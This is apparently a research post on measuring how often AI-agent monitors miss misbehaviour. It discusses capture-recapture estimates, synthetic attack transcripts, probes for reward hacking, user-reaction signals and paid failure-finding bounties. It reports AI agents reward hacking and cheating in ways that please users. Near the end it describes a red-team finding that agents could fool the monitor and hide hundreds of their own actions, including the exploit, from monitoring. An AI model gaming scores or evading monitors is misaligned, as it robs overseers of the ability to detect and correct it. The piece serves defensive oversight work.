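This is capture-recapture again, with employees in place of the rule. In the earlier example, half the bad sessions are blatant, and the monitor misses 5% of those and 35% of the subtle ones. If employees report 30 blatant cases, the monitor will catch 28 or 29 of them on average, and all 30 about a fifth of the time. The operator would then estimate the monitor's recall at 95% to 100%, when it is actually 80%. Even if the monitor catches all 30, the operator can conclude only that it probably misses no more than about 10% of the kind of case that employees report.

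OpenAI and Anthropic also use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. These can include subtle misbehaviour that no employee would notice, and the company knows how many there are. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard some, so if a monitor flagged 80% of the attacks and the filters kept 75% of those, people would see only 60%. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, the delay before detection and the fraction of all output that the companies monitor. It adds that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

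### Looking at different evidence

Another way to find shared misses is to add a check that uses evidence that neither the monitor nor the rule has. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. A probe might respond to a session whose transcript looks harmless. Sessions that only the probe flags would be good candidates for review, although using different evidence does not ensure different errors. In the fact-checking experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, the errors of two models' probes were as strongly correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

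Results that become known later can also help find missed cases. In *BAITBENCH*, hidden data shows whether a gain was real. On the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden results was about 1.0 for runs that the judges called reward hacking and 0.01 for the others. But the judges had seen the hidden results, so Prasad and colleagues treat the gap as a sanity check on the verdicts, not as independent validation. An operator can get independent evidence by keeping such results from the monitor and reviewing the sessions it passed that later turned out badly.

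Users' reactions can reveal a problem that was not visible when the agent acted. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then look for a cause in the assistant's behaviour. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. The misunderstanding became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained that the data had gone.

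If shared misses in the running example were also twice as likely in sessions with unhappy users, an auditor would need to review about 340 of those sessions to find each one, instead of 687. Nearly all of these sessions would still be benign. User reactions are also a poor guide to cheating that makes the user happy. Someone whose tests now pass has no reason to complain until the software fails, and an agent that works unattended may have no user to react.

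### Paying people to find failures

In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find examples that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more the further the prediction was from the truth. The largest rewards therefore went to errors the classifier made with great confidence. An algorithm that selects only uncertain cases for labelling would never find these. Participants found more errors than conventional methods did, and many more confident ones. Their examples often revealed whole areas that the model had failed to learn, rather than isolated errors.

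One way to find cases that both miss is to pay people to make an agent misbehave in ways that neither the monitor nor the rule-based check flags, and to pay them more when the monitor's suspicion score is lower. Every success is a case that both missed, so reviewers spend no time on cases that the checks already catch. Someone must confirm that the agent misbehaved, or participants will earn money by passing off harmless sessions as misbehavior.

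According to Bot Mutiny, Rein and Kaufman found in their exercise that agents could probably write inputs that made the monitor fail. They also discovered a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored, including the steps of the exploit itself. A random sample of monitored sessions, however large, would be very unlikely to reveal this second flaw because it would not contain those actions.

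The number of failures that people find depends on their skill, their time and the reward, so it doesn't estimate how many occur in ordinary use. Ten successful tricks could correspond to thousands of real sessions or to none. An operator can find out by searching past sessions for each trick, using a new rule if the trick leaves a fixed pattern and otherwise a monitor that has been given some examples. The random audit should continue, since it can find misbehaviour that nobody thought to try.
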